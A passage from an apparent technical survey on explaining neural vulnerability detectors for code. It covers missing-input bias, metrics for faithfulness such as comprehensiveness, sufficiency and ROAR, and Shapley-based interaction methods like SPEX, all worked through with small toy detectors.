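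Feng and colleagues had also trained on shortened inputs, but with the opposite target, rewarding the model for being uncertain about them. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the average shortened question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can at least interpret. Training on inputs with random words removed did not have this effect.

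The two remedies differ on what a model should output when most of its input is missing. This difference matters more for code than for film reviews. If the training copy of a safe function loses `if (n <= 64)`, keeping the original label trains the detector to treat an unchecked `memcpy` as safe. Rewarding uncertainty avoids that error, but it also trains the detector to react to incompleteness itself.

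*VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) avoided the dilemma by training on complete programs. It used GPT-4o-mini to add or remove an input-validation flaw in C functions with as few changes as possible, and gave each edited function the opposite label. A graph-based detector trained only on original functions classified both the original and its edited version correctly in 4.5% of pairs. Training on an equal mix of original and edited functions raised this to 95.8%.

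For one function, they also removed parts of the program graph and observed how the importance of the other parts changed. In the detector trained on originals, the largest effects centred on `EPERM`, a standard error code unrelated to the flaw. After mixed training, removing the unchecked array access itself had a large effect.

These gains are probably overstated. GPT-4o-mini wrote 97% of the vulnerable functions in the dataset and only 3% of the safe ones, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's edits. The experiment supports training on realistic variants, but it did not include programs with missing tokens, so it doesn't show that the method of Hase and colleagues would make deletion scores for code more trustworthy.

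Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes much less computation than retraining and leaves the network unchanged. MCal replaces the network's raw class scores, z, with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on damaged inputs agree with the model's own predictions on the complete ones. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did. Replacement methods gave inconsistent results, and in the text tasks "replacement" meant deleting tokens instead of overwriting them.

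When a detector's output depends on a single raw score t, with a higher t meaning a higher probability of "vulnerable", MCal turns t into αt + β. If α is positive, this can change the size of each token's leave-one-out score but not the order of the tokens. The correction can reorder tokens only for methods that combine copies with different amounts missing and correct each amount separately. MCal also needs the raw scores, which a remote service may not return.

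A more basic problem with retraining is that it produces a different model, whose explanations may not hold for the one already in use. A company can accept this if it plans to deploy the retrained version, but an outside auditor usually can't.

### Withholding an input from VulnLens

VulnLens, a vulnerability detector for C and C++, shows how hard it is to interpret a missing input even with a good control. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write seven descriptions of each function, on topics such as data flow and memory access. The prompts told the model not to say whether the function was vulnerable. A separate detector then learned to classify functions from the code and the descriptions together.

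They tested this detector with and without the descriptions, and trained another detector on code alone. The table gives their results, in percent, on 526 test functions, 266 of them vulnerable. The last column follows from the precision and recall.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with descriptions | 75.5 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 77.2 | about 301 |
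| Trained with descriptions, tested without | 71.3 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 67.1 | about 193 |
| Trained and tested on code alone | 67.9 | 66.4 | 73.7 | 69.9 | about 295 |

Withholding the descriptions lowered F1 by 10.1 points, but the detector that never had them scored only 7.3 points below the full one. The 2.8-point difference may be due to the unfamiliar input, and the remaining 7.3 points to the missing information.

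The accuracy scores are evidence against this, since the detector tested without its descriptions scored 71.3% and the one trained on code alone scored 67.9%. The biggest change was that it flagged fewer functions, about 193, down from 301, so it missed many more vulnerabilities but raised fewer false alarms. Much of the 2.8-point gap in F1 may therefore arise because the detector predicted "not vulnerable" more often, rather than because it became worse at telling the two classes apart.

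That shift looks like missingness bias, but it could also come from the loss of real evidence. The descriptions often mention a missing check, which is evidence for "vulnerable", so a detector without that evidence should flag fewer functions. Lowering the threshold until the detector again flagged about 300 functions would help separate lost accuracy from a shifted threshold, but it would not show why the shift occurred.

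Trad and colleagues treat the 10.1 points as a measure of how much the trained detector relies on the descriptions under a shift in its inputs, and the 7.3 points as the better estimate of what the descriptions add. This seems right, but the 7.3-point figure comes from comparing two detectors, and the one trained on code alone may have learned to extract from the code what the other took from the descriptions. Tests of explanations that retrain the model have the same problem.

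### Replacing tokens with likely ones

Another approach is to keep the changed input realistic. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to replace a word in an English prompt with a neutral one that fits the context, because omitting words often disrupts the grammar and makes the response erratic. For code, *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) rejects random token noise for similar reasons and uses only changes that preserve what the program does.

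*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, by Jürgen Cito and colleagues at Facebook, bases its explanations on realistic replacements. Each explanation is a small edit that changes the model's prediction. The correct answer must change too, and the edited code must be natural, meaning that it could have come from the same source as the training data. Without these conditions, the definition would also cover adversarial examples, which are edits designed to fool a model.

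The search works as follows:

1. Mask one token and have a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden tokens, propose likely replacements.
2. Insert each replacement and run the model being explained. If the prediction flips, record the edit as an explanation.
3. If no replacement works, keep the token as a candidate for a larger edit.
4. Take the most promising candidate, add one more token, and have the language model fill in all the masked positions together.
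5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

When a name occurs several times, the method changes every occurrence. Engineers had said in early interviews that renaming a class in one place but not another was neither plausible nor useful.

Cito and colleagues applied the method to three BERT-based models that check proposed code changes at Facebook. One predicts whether a change will slow the software down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether it lets untrusted data spread. In their running example, the performance model flags a change that calls `genHandle`. Replacing the call with `genSimple` removes the warning, which points the developer to the likely cause. Replacing the function's return value with `5` could also remove the warning, but only because the resulting code is nonsense unlike anything in the training data.

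Three engineers and researchers at Facebook judged explanations for 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful, and correctly decided whether the model's warning was justified in 26 cases. Unreasonable explanations helped them decide, because they took them as a sign that the warning was false. The results are encouraging, but nobody judged the same predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how many of the 26 correct decisions were due to the explanations. The study's breakdown covers only the performance and screenshot models.

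The third model was used to compare replacement with SEDC, which deletes tokens in growing combinations until the prediction flips. Experts had already written down why certain code changes were risky, and an explanation won if it matched the expert's reasons. If both matched, the shorter one won. Replacement won or tied in 10 of 11 cases, and deletion won or tied in 2.

This is weaker evidence for replacement than the score makes it look. Cito and colleagues started with 30 code changes and kept only the 11 for which their own method, replacement, found an explanation of five tokens or fewer. Replacement was therefore certain to succeed on all 11, while deletion found no explanation for 4 of them. For the other 7, the average explanation was almost the same length, at 3.2 tokens with replacement and 3.5 with deletion. It is unknown how deletion would have done on the 19 discarded changes.

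Replacement also has more chances than deletion to flip the prediction, because a given set of tokens can be deleted in only one way, while a language model can propose many ways to fill the gaps. Some of the extra flips may come from quirks of the model. The winning method was the one that agreed with the experts, so the comparison measures plausibility rather than fidelity.

A likely replacement is not always meaningful. Some proposed replacements called methods that did not exist. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, the example for the third model renames the variable `$content` to `$count` throughout, and the warning about untrusted data disappears. Consistent renaming does not change where data flows, so the correct answer stays the same and the edit fails the paper's own condition for a counterfactual. The edit is closer to an adversarial example, but it still shows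 that the prediction depended on a variable's name.

### Odd inputs and real behaviour

The `$content` case supports the remaining reply, that a model's behaviour on odd inputs is still part of how it behaves. Feng and colleagues make this point with a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised. The word "Broncos" was removed first because the model's confidence barely depended on it, although without it nobody could tell which team the question meant. They consider this a failure of the model, not of the method that exposed it.

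They also found that different networks sometimes share this behaviour. They gave 50 shortened inputs per class from a three-class task to a network with a different design, and it made the same prediction as the original network 81% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. Random starting weights can't easily explain that much agreement, so some of these fragments probably reflect patterns that both networks learned from the data. This limits Hase and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it.

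Even if a perturbed program is still valid, a changed prediction may not reflect a changed meaning. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that language models still rely too heavily on names, and that the remedies it tried only partly solved the problem. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) had models predict the output of short programs after either rewriting the programs without changing their meaning or replacing the input values with others of a suitable type. Performance generally fell a little, but GPT-5.2's fell substantially.

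A model's reaction to an odd input matters more if the model could receive that input in practice. An attacker trying to get a flaw past a detector can rename every variable but usually has to submit code that compiles. The detector's reaction to `$count` is therefore a practical weakness, while its reaction to `if (n 64)` matters mainly if the detector also runs on unfinished code, for example in an editor.

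## How is the fidelity of an explanation measured?

Any perturbation method can produce a wrong explanation, and there is no list of the tokens the model really used to check it against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to a network, we would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore measure fidelity indirectly. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) trace most of the tests to the principle that changing an important part of the input should change the prediction a lot.

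In the formulas below, x is a function that a detector labels "vulnerable" and S is the set of tokens in an explanation. Removing S from x leaves x∖S, and removing everything except S leaves x_S. If the prediction is "not vulnerable", 1 − M(x) replaces M(x).

### How closely a surrogate matches the model

Some methods fit a simple surrogate model, g, to the detector's outputs on perturbed copies of x, and read the token scores from g. An obvious check is how far g's outputs are from the detector's. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, a surrogate method for security software, use the root-mean-square error (RMSE). They explain n inputs, fit a separate surrogate gᵢ for each input xᵢ, and compute

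RMSE at the explained inputs = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (M(xᵢ) − gᵢ(xᵢ))² )

Each surrogate contributes a single comparison, at the input it explains. The 500 perturbed copies used to fit it don't appear in the formula, although its token scores are predictions about what happens when tokens change. To test those predictions, one needs the error over the neighbourhood of x, measured on N perturbed copies x′ⱼ that preferably played no part in the fitting:

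RMSE over the neighbourhood of x = √( (1/N) · Σⱼ (M(x′ⱼ) − g(x′ⱼ))² )

The two measures can rank surrogates in opposite orders. The table compares two surrogates for the "both" detector, which outputs 0.9 only when calls A and B are both present. One surrogate is a constant, and the other is the linear model that best fits all four combinations of calls.

| Surrogate | Error at the explained input | RMSE over the four combinations |
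|---|---|---|
| g = 0.9 | 0 | 0.69 |
| g = −0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The constant surrogate matches the model's output exactly at the explained input but contains no information about either call. Guo and colleagues take a low RMSE to mean that the surrogate's decision boundary is close to the detector's, but their RMSE compares each surrogate with the detector at only one point, which isn't enough to show that.

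The neighbourhood error is a better measure, but it depends on the perturbation method and the number of tokens changed at a time. It also evaluates the whole surrogate, while an analyst usually sees only the few tokens with the largest scores. It doesn't apply to methods without a surrogate, such as leave-one-out scoring.

### Tests that count labels

Guo and colleagues therefore also test the selected tokens directly, in three ways:

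- The **deduction test**, a kind of deletion test, removes S from x. If S was important, the label should change.
- The **augmentation test** takes a random input with the opposite label and overwrites part of it with the values of S from x. The label should change to that of x.
- The **synthetic test** keeps S and fills the rest of x with random values. The label should stay the same.

All three use the positive classification rate (PCR):

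PCR = changed inputs that receive x's original label / all changed inputs

"Positive" here means "same label as x", even if that label is "not vulnerable". A faithful explanation should have a low PCR in the deduction test and a high PCR in the other two tests.

The augmentation test assumes that a feature means the same thing in different inputs. This is reasonable for one of the systems that Guo and colleagues explained, a malicious-PDF detector that uses 135 fixed features, such as the number of JavaScript markers. It is much less reasonable for C code, because the fourth token of one function is unrelated to the fourth token of another. Copying `<=` from one function to the other will usually produce nonsense.

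The synthetic test has a different weakness, because its result depends on how the detector classifies random code. If the detector classifies 80% of random token sequences as vulnerable, an explanation containing no tokens has a PCR of about 80% on vulnerable functions. An explanation should at least beat a random choice of equally many tokens, and Guo and colleagues include this comparison. The number of tokens must be equal because removing more tokens generally affects the prediction more.

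Counting labels also discards information, because the PCR ignores any change in probability that doesn't flip the label.

### Tests that record probabilities

Warnecke and colleagues use the probability itself. Their descriptive accuracy is what remains of it after the k most relevant tokens are gone:

DA_k(x) = M(x without its k most relevant tokens)

They average this over many inputs, plot it against k and compute the area under the curve. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because removing the right tokens first makes the probability fall quickly.

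One of their examples is a program slice that reserves space for 50 wide characters and then copies 100 into it. Integrated gradients, a white-box method, highlights the call to `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer. LIME, which fits a linear surrogate, highlights the `memmove` that causes the overflow and scores `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A security expert would probably prefer LIME's explanation, but that preference is a judgement of plausibility. Fidelity can be assessed without an expert by comparing how fast the probability falls under each ranking.

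The curve depends only on how the tokens are ranked by relevance, so a method that marks half the program as relevant can still score well. Warnecke and colleagues therefore separately measure how many relevance values are close to zero.

The most widely used pair of measures comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer:

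comprehensiveness = M(x) − M(x∖S)

sufficiency = M(x) − M(x_S)

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing S, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only S, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores. The two measures are graded versions of the earlier distinction between necessary and sufficient tokens. DeYoung and colleagues offered them as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

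Both depend on the size of S, so later papers average over several sizes. Hase and colleagues use the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and Zhou and Shah use every size from zero to the whole input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the same two ideas, counting changed predictions. It compares explanations that name single tokens with ones that name interacting spans of text. Spans contain more tokens, which would give those explanations an unfair advantage, so it adjusts the number of items taken from each explanation so that all explanations perturb the same number of tokens.

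A fragment can get a better sufficiency score by making the model overconfident. When Feng and colleagues shortened the Tesla question to "did", the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, so the sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower scores count as better, so "did" outscores a fragment that preserves the model's confidence exactly, which would score 0. Negative scores aren't rare; in the experiments of Hase and colleagues, the best average sufficiency on a dataset of clinical-trial reports was about −0.21.

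These scores also depend on how one removes tokens, a problem that *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) considers common to many explanation methods and the metrics that evaluate them. Training a model on damaged inputs also changes its scores. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues found that the comprehensiveness of explanations from one search method fell from 0.56 to 0.32 for networks trained this way. They suggest that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs it has never learned to handle. Thus, one can use comprehensiveness to compare explanations of one model under one kind of perturbation, but a higher score for a different model doesn't mean that its explanations are more faithful.

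Zhou and Shah describe four other measures:

| Measure | What it records | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Decision flip | How often removing the top token changes the label | Higher |
| Fraction to flip | The share of tokens one must remove, most important first, to change the label | Lower |
| Deletion rank correlation | Whether tokens with higher scores cause larger drops when removed one at a time | Higher |
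| Insertion rank correlation | Whether the probability rises steadily as tokens return, least important first | Higher |

Zhou and Shah found that a random ranking scored 0.60 on insertion rank correlation, higher than all six explanation methods they tried, and concluded that the measure was fundamentally flawed. A likely reason for the result is that a good ranking leaves the few decisive tokens until last. The probability then fluctuates for most of the test and jumps at the end, whereas a random ranking makes it rise more gradually.

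### One explanation with opposite scores

The two toy detectors show why comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. Suppose an explanation names only call A. The "either" detector outputs 0.9 whether we remove A, which leaves B, or keep only A. The "both" detector outputs 0.1 in each case.

| Explanation | Detector | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Either" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
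| A | "Both" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| A and B | "Either" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| A and B | "Both" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

For the "either" detector, A scores as useless on comprehensiveness and perfect on sufficiency. For the "both" detector, the scores are reversed. Both results are correct, because A is sufficient but not necessary in the first case and necessary but not sufficient in the second. A study that reports only one measure can therefore make the same explanation look excellent or worthless, depending on which one it reports.

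Naming both calls in the explanation gives the best possible scores for both detectors, so we can no longer tell from the scores whether either call is enough on its own or both are needed. WheaCha's wheat has the same drawback.

Averaging over sizes helps somewhat. Suppose the snippet also contains a token C that neither detector responds to, and compare a ranking that puts B second with one that puts C second. With Zhou and Shah's averages, which run from no tokens to all three, the scores are:

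| Ranking | "Either": comprehensiveness | "Either": sufficiency | "Both": comprehensiveness | "Both": sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first ranking is clearly better for both detectors, but only comprehensiveness shows this when the calls are substitutes, and only sufficiency shows it when they work together. It makes sense to report both measures, since nobody knows in advance which kind of logic a trained detector has learned.

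### Removing tokens and retraining

All the deletion tests so far may confuse missing evidence with damaged input. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("RemOve And Retrain") to separate the two. They developed it for images, and it works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
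3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do the same with a random ranking, which a good explanation method should beat by causing a larger loss of accuracy.

If M_t is the network retrained after removing a fraction t of each image, the result is

loss at t = accuracy of M on intact images − accuracy of M_t on altered images

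When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the original network's inability to handle the altered images, which still contained plenty of information.

The drawback of retraining is that M_t is a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That seems fair, but the opposite result is harder to interpret. For example, suppose a detector responds only to call A, with M = 0.1 + 0.8a, and A and B always occur together in the training data. A detector retrained without A can learn to use B instead, so accuracy does not fall and the explanation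 "A" gets no credit under ROAR. Yet "A" fully explains the original detector, and an ordinary deletion test would show a drop from 0.9 to 0.1.

Their experiment on artificial data illustrates the same problem, although they interpret it differently. Only 4 of the 16 features carried any signal about the label, and they tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the other 12 first. Removing those 12 quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy when the model was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy held until the removals reached the 4 informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining gave a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

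But all 16 features also contained the same random noise. A linear model can use the 12 features without signal to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other 4, and the least-squares method used in the experiment would find this solution. Removing the 12 features then breaks a calculation that the model performs. The deletion test therefore correctly identified what the model used, while ROAR correctly identified what the task requires.

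ROAR has other weaknesses:

- A retrained network may learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. In code, if an explanation method tends to remove tokens near the start of vulnerable functions and near the end of safe ones, the gaps themselves could reveal the label.
- Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that altering an attribution without consulting the model or the data can often improve its ROAR score, although this cannot add information about the model. They trace the effect to a bias towards blurry attributions. The equivalent for code would be to spread each token's score over its neighbours, which might have a similar advantage.
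- ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot tell an analyst whether the explanation of one particular warning is faithful.

Zou and colleagues apply the idea of retraining to vulnerability detectors. They fine-tune one detector on intact code and another on code stripped of the tokens that an explanation method considers important. They then compare the detectors' predicted labels (class change) and their predicted probabilities of "vulnerable" (vulnerable probability change). Both measures depend on the assumption that any difference between the detectors comes from the missing tokens, but two training runs can also differ by chance. A convincing comparison therefore needs repeated runs and a control detector fine-tuned on code with equally many random tokens removed. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every setting to account for this chance variation.

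The two approaches gave different results for VulnLens. Withholding the descriptions from the trained detector lowered F1 more than training a new detector without them did.

### Searching for a high score

A leave-one-out score is the drop in the model's output when one token is removed, so testing these scores by removing single tokens compares the method with its own measurements. Zhou and Shah prove that no other method can beat leave-one-out on decision flip or deletion rank correlation.

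They then show that the same approach works, at least approximately, for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their method is a beam search, which builds a ranking one token at a time:

1. Try every token as the most important one, and compute the part of the score that this choice determines.
2. Keep the best 100 of these partial rankings.
3. Extend each with every remaining token, and again keep the best 100.
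4. Continue until the rankings are complete, and return the best.

On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, the search scored 0.72 for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. LIME, the best of five standard methods, scored 0.65 and took slightly longer.

A deletion test is circular when applied to a method that searches for damaging deletions, because the method will do well whether or not it has found anything else of interest about the model. Even a simple search can work. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of tokens and kept whichever scored best, allowing about 1,000 model runs per explanation. This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

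Hase and colleagues defend searching for explanations against an objection by De Cao and colleagues, who imagine a network that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" returns a single 8, although the network counted every 8 and every 1. Hase and colleagues reply that if the best solution to a problem is disappointing, the problem was badly stated. To find all the counted digits, one would first define what it means for a model to use a digit, then search for explanations that satisfy that definition.

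If fidelity means the effect of deleting tokens on this model's output, the reply is correct, and direct search is the right method. It would be strange to prefer a method that approximates the same quantity less well. But the high score then shows only that the search worked, not that the explanation is faithful in any other sense or that this effect is what an analyst wants to know. Zhou and Shah make the related point that any explanation method will always get the best score on a measure that rates explanations by their similarity to that method's output.

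Tests that Zhou and Shah's beam search did not optimise provide better evidence. The search needed the fewest removals to change the label, at 25% of the words compared with 28% for LIME, but its deletion rank correlation was 0.44, below LIME's 0.53. It therefore doesn't seem to have improved the score it optimised at the expense of every other measure. However, all these measures delete words from the same sentences and run the same model, so they are not very independent.

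They also ran a test in which they partly knew the right answer. They gave sentences random labels, then planted cues that matched the labels, so that a new model could be accurate only by using the cues. When the cue was one inserted word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", the beam search, LIME and leave-one-out scoring always ranked it first. When the cues were small substitutions throughout the sentence, such as "a" for "the", only 54% to 60% of the beam search's top-ranked words were ones that could carry a cue, and no method exceeded 65%. The right answer is still incomplete in this test because a model with many redundant cues may use only some of them.

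For practical purposes, Zhou and Shah recommend comparing how well people do a task, such as finding a false pattern that a model has learned, with and without an explanation. This avoids the circularity, but it measures usefulness, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment.

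## Why can tokens matter together when none matters alone?

If a C program makes two unchecked copies, `strcpy(name, argv[1]);` and `strcpy(path, argv[2]);`, fixing only one leaves it vulnerable. A good detector should therefore keep its score high when an analyst deletes either call. Such tokens are redundant, meaning that either is enough to produce the effect. In a conjunction, the effect needs both tokens. For example, `free(p);` and `p->len = 0;` are each harmless alone, but running the second after the first writes to released memory. Deleting either statement removes this flaw.

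The "either" and "both" detectors are minimal versions of these two patterns. For "either", the leave-one-out scores are both 0, although deleting both calls lowers the output by 0.8. For "both", the scores of 0.8 and 0.8 add up to 1.6, twice the real drop. The totals are wrong because each score measures the effect of deleting one call while the other is still in place. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

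A bounds check and the call it guards combine in another way. In `if (n <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);`, the copy is dangerous only without the check, and the check matters only because there is a copy to protect. Let a = 1 if the call is present and b = 1 if the check is present. A "guard" detector then computes

M_guard = 0.1 + 0.8 · a · (1 − b)

The model outputs 0.9 for an unguarded call and 0.1 otherwise. On the full line, the leave-one-out score is −0.8 for the check and 0 for the call, so the scores don't show any connection between the two.

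### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a prediction, one starts with an empty program, puts the tokens back in a random order, and records how much the output changes when token i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average change over all possible orders. If M(T) is the output when only the tokens in T are present, and n is the number of tokens,

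φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · ( M(T with i) − M(T) )

The sum covers every set T that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in T arrive before i. With two calls there are only two orders:

| Detector | Change if A arrives first | Change if A arrives second | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.4 |
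| "Both" | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.4 |

Call B also gets 0.4 in each case. Shapley values add up to the difference between the full program's output and the empty program's, here 0.8, so the totals are now right. But the two detectors get identical explanations. Any other rule that divides the 0.8 between A and B and treats interchangeable calls equally would give the same result, because A and B are interchangeable in both detectors.

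For the guard detector, the call gets 0.4 and the check −0.4. This is more informative than leave-one-out scoring, which gave the call nothing.

### Measuring the interaction

To tell redundancy from conjunction, one needs a separate number for the pair:

I(A, B) = M(A and B) − M(A only) − M(B only) + M(neither)

- "Either": 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8
- "Both": 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8

We can get the same number from the table above by subtracting the change when A arrives first from the change when A arrives second. The Shapley value averages those two changes, so it does not show the difference between them, which is what the interaction measures.

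A negative interaction can occur without redundancy. The guard detector has an interaction of 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.8, even though the check cannot substitute for the copy. Identifying redundancy therefore also requires looking at the single effects. Each call in the "either" detector raises the output when it is alone, while the check alone leaves the guard detector's output unchanged.

With more than two tokens, the interaction of a pair also depends on which other tokens are present. Suppose a function contains three unsafe copies, A, B and C, any of which is enough for a score of 0.9. The interaction of A and B is −0.8 when C is missing and 0 when C is present. An interaction index averages the pair's interaction over such contexts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these indices, which differ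 in how much weight they give to contexts of each size. The Shapley interaction index gives −0.4 for A and B.

### The degree of token association

Zou and colleagues, who explain vulnerability detectors by searching for combinations of tokens, use a measure of their own, the degree of token association. If J is a set of tokens and h is another token,

association = |M(x − J) − M(x − J − h)| − |M(x) − M(x − h)|

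The minus signs inside the brackets stand for deletion. The first term is the effect of deleting h once J has gone, and the second is the effect of deleting h from the intact program. With J = A and h = B, the toy detectors give

- "Either": |0.9 − 0.1| − |0.9 − 0.9| = +0.8
- "Both": |0.1 − 0.1| − |0.9 − 0.1| = −0.8

These signs are the reverse of those of the interaction, because association subtracts the effect of h with J from its effect without J, while the interaction subtracts the second from the first. A rule that keeps only large positive values therefore finds the redundant pair and misses the conjunction. Each call in the "both" detector already has a leave-one-out score of 0.8, so a search that also considers single tokens would find both calls, but the analyst would not learn that they work only together.

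The absolute values cause a different problem by making the result depend on which token is deleted first. In the guard detector, deleting the check and then the call gives +0.8, and the reverse order gives −0.8. The table shows the results for all three detectors, with the call as A and the check as B in the last column.

| Measure | "Either" | "Both" | "Guard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores of A and B | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and −0.8 |
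| Shapley values of A and B | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and −0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Association, A deleted first | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Association, B deleted first | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

### The cost of looking at every combination

The exact Shapley value uses all 2ⁿ subsets of a program's n tokens, which for 100 tokens means about 10³⁰ queries. Deleting every token and every pair of tokens once takes only 5,051 queries for the same program, including one for the original, because 100 tokens form 4,950 pairs. But a 500-token function has 124,750 pairs.

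Deleting pairs of tokens still doesn't reveal the redundancy in the function with three unsafe copies, because removing any two leaves the score at 0.9. Finding it requires deleting triples, and 100 tokens have 161,700 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 input features, where a feature is a word, a sentence or some other unit of the input.

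### Finding a few large interactions

SPEX gets past this limit by assuming that only a few interactions are large and that each of them involves few features. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible set of features T:

M(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(number of features in both S and T) · F(T)

Here S is the set of features left unmasked, and F(T) is a fixed coefficient. The "both" detector has coefficients of 0.3 for the empty set, −0.2 for each call and +0.2 for the pair. The "either" detector has 0.7 for the empty set, −0.2 for each call and −0.2 for the pair. The single calls have the same coefficients in the two detectors, but the pair's coefficient is positive for conjunction ("both") and negative for redundancy ("either").

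The difficulty is finding the large coefficients among 2ⁿ candidates. SPEX borrows a technique from communications engineering:

1. Query the model on masks arranged so that the outputs reveal sums of coefficients, each sum covering a large group of sets.
2. Since few coefficients are large, many groups should contain only one.
3. Repeat the queries with a chosen selection of features switched, so that masked features become visible and visible ones masked. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched features.
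4. Work out from the pattern of sign changes which features are in the set, using an error-correcting code to allow for noise.
5. Use the coefficients found so far to untangle the groups that contained several, and try again.

SPEX takes about 20,000 queries for 100 features and works for inputs of about 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and on two sets of questions about text passages. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs that the explanation predicts. SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that score each feature separately.

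GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values, attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with a synonym changed little, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. The example is persuasive, but four replacements disturb a prompt more than one or two do. Replacing the four words that SHAP ranked highest would have been a fairer comparison.

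### Fewer queries

Twenty thousand queries for one explanation is a lot if each is a call to a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity. When a set of features had one of the largest coefficients, usually more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature did too. Decision trees learn functions with this hierarchy well, so ProxySPEX masks the input at random, fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs, and calculates the coefficients from the trees.

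On four datasets of text and images, its explanations were on average 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive fit, which gives each feature a single weight and adds the weights up. In the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked, about 200 coefficients were enough for nearly all of that faithfulness. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n · log₂ n masks for n features. For a 500-token function, that is roughly 9,000 to 36,000 queries, compared with 501 for leave-one-out scoring.

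An interaction calculated from the trees describes the trees, not necessarily the model. To address this, Thies and colleagues developed ProxySHAP, which calculates the trees' interactions exactly and then estimates a correction from the gap between the trees and the model. Over 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX with few queries and lower error than an older method, KernelSHAP-IQ, with many. However, the correction can add more noise than it removes, because the bound on its variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) for interactions among k features. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, and most functions have far more tokens than that.

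Modeling interactions can also improve single-token scores. Kernel SHAP, a standard estimator of Shapley values, fits a linear surrogate to the model. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to this surrogate and estimates the Shapley values more accurately.

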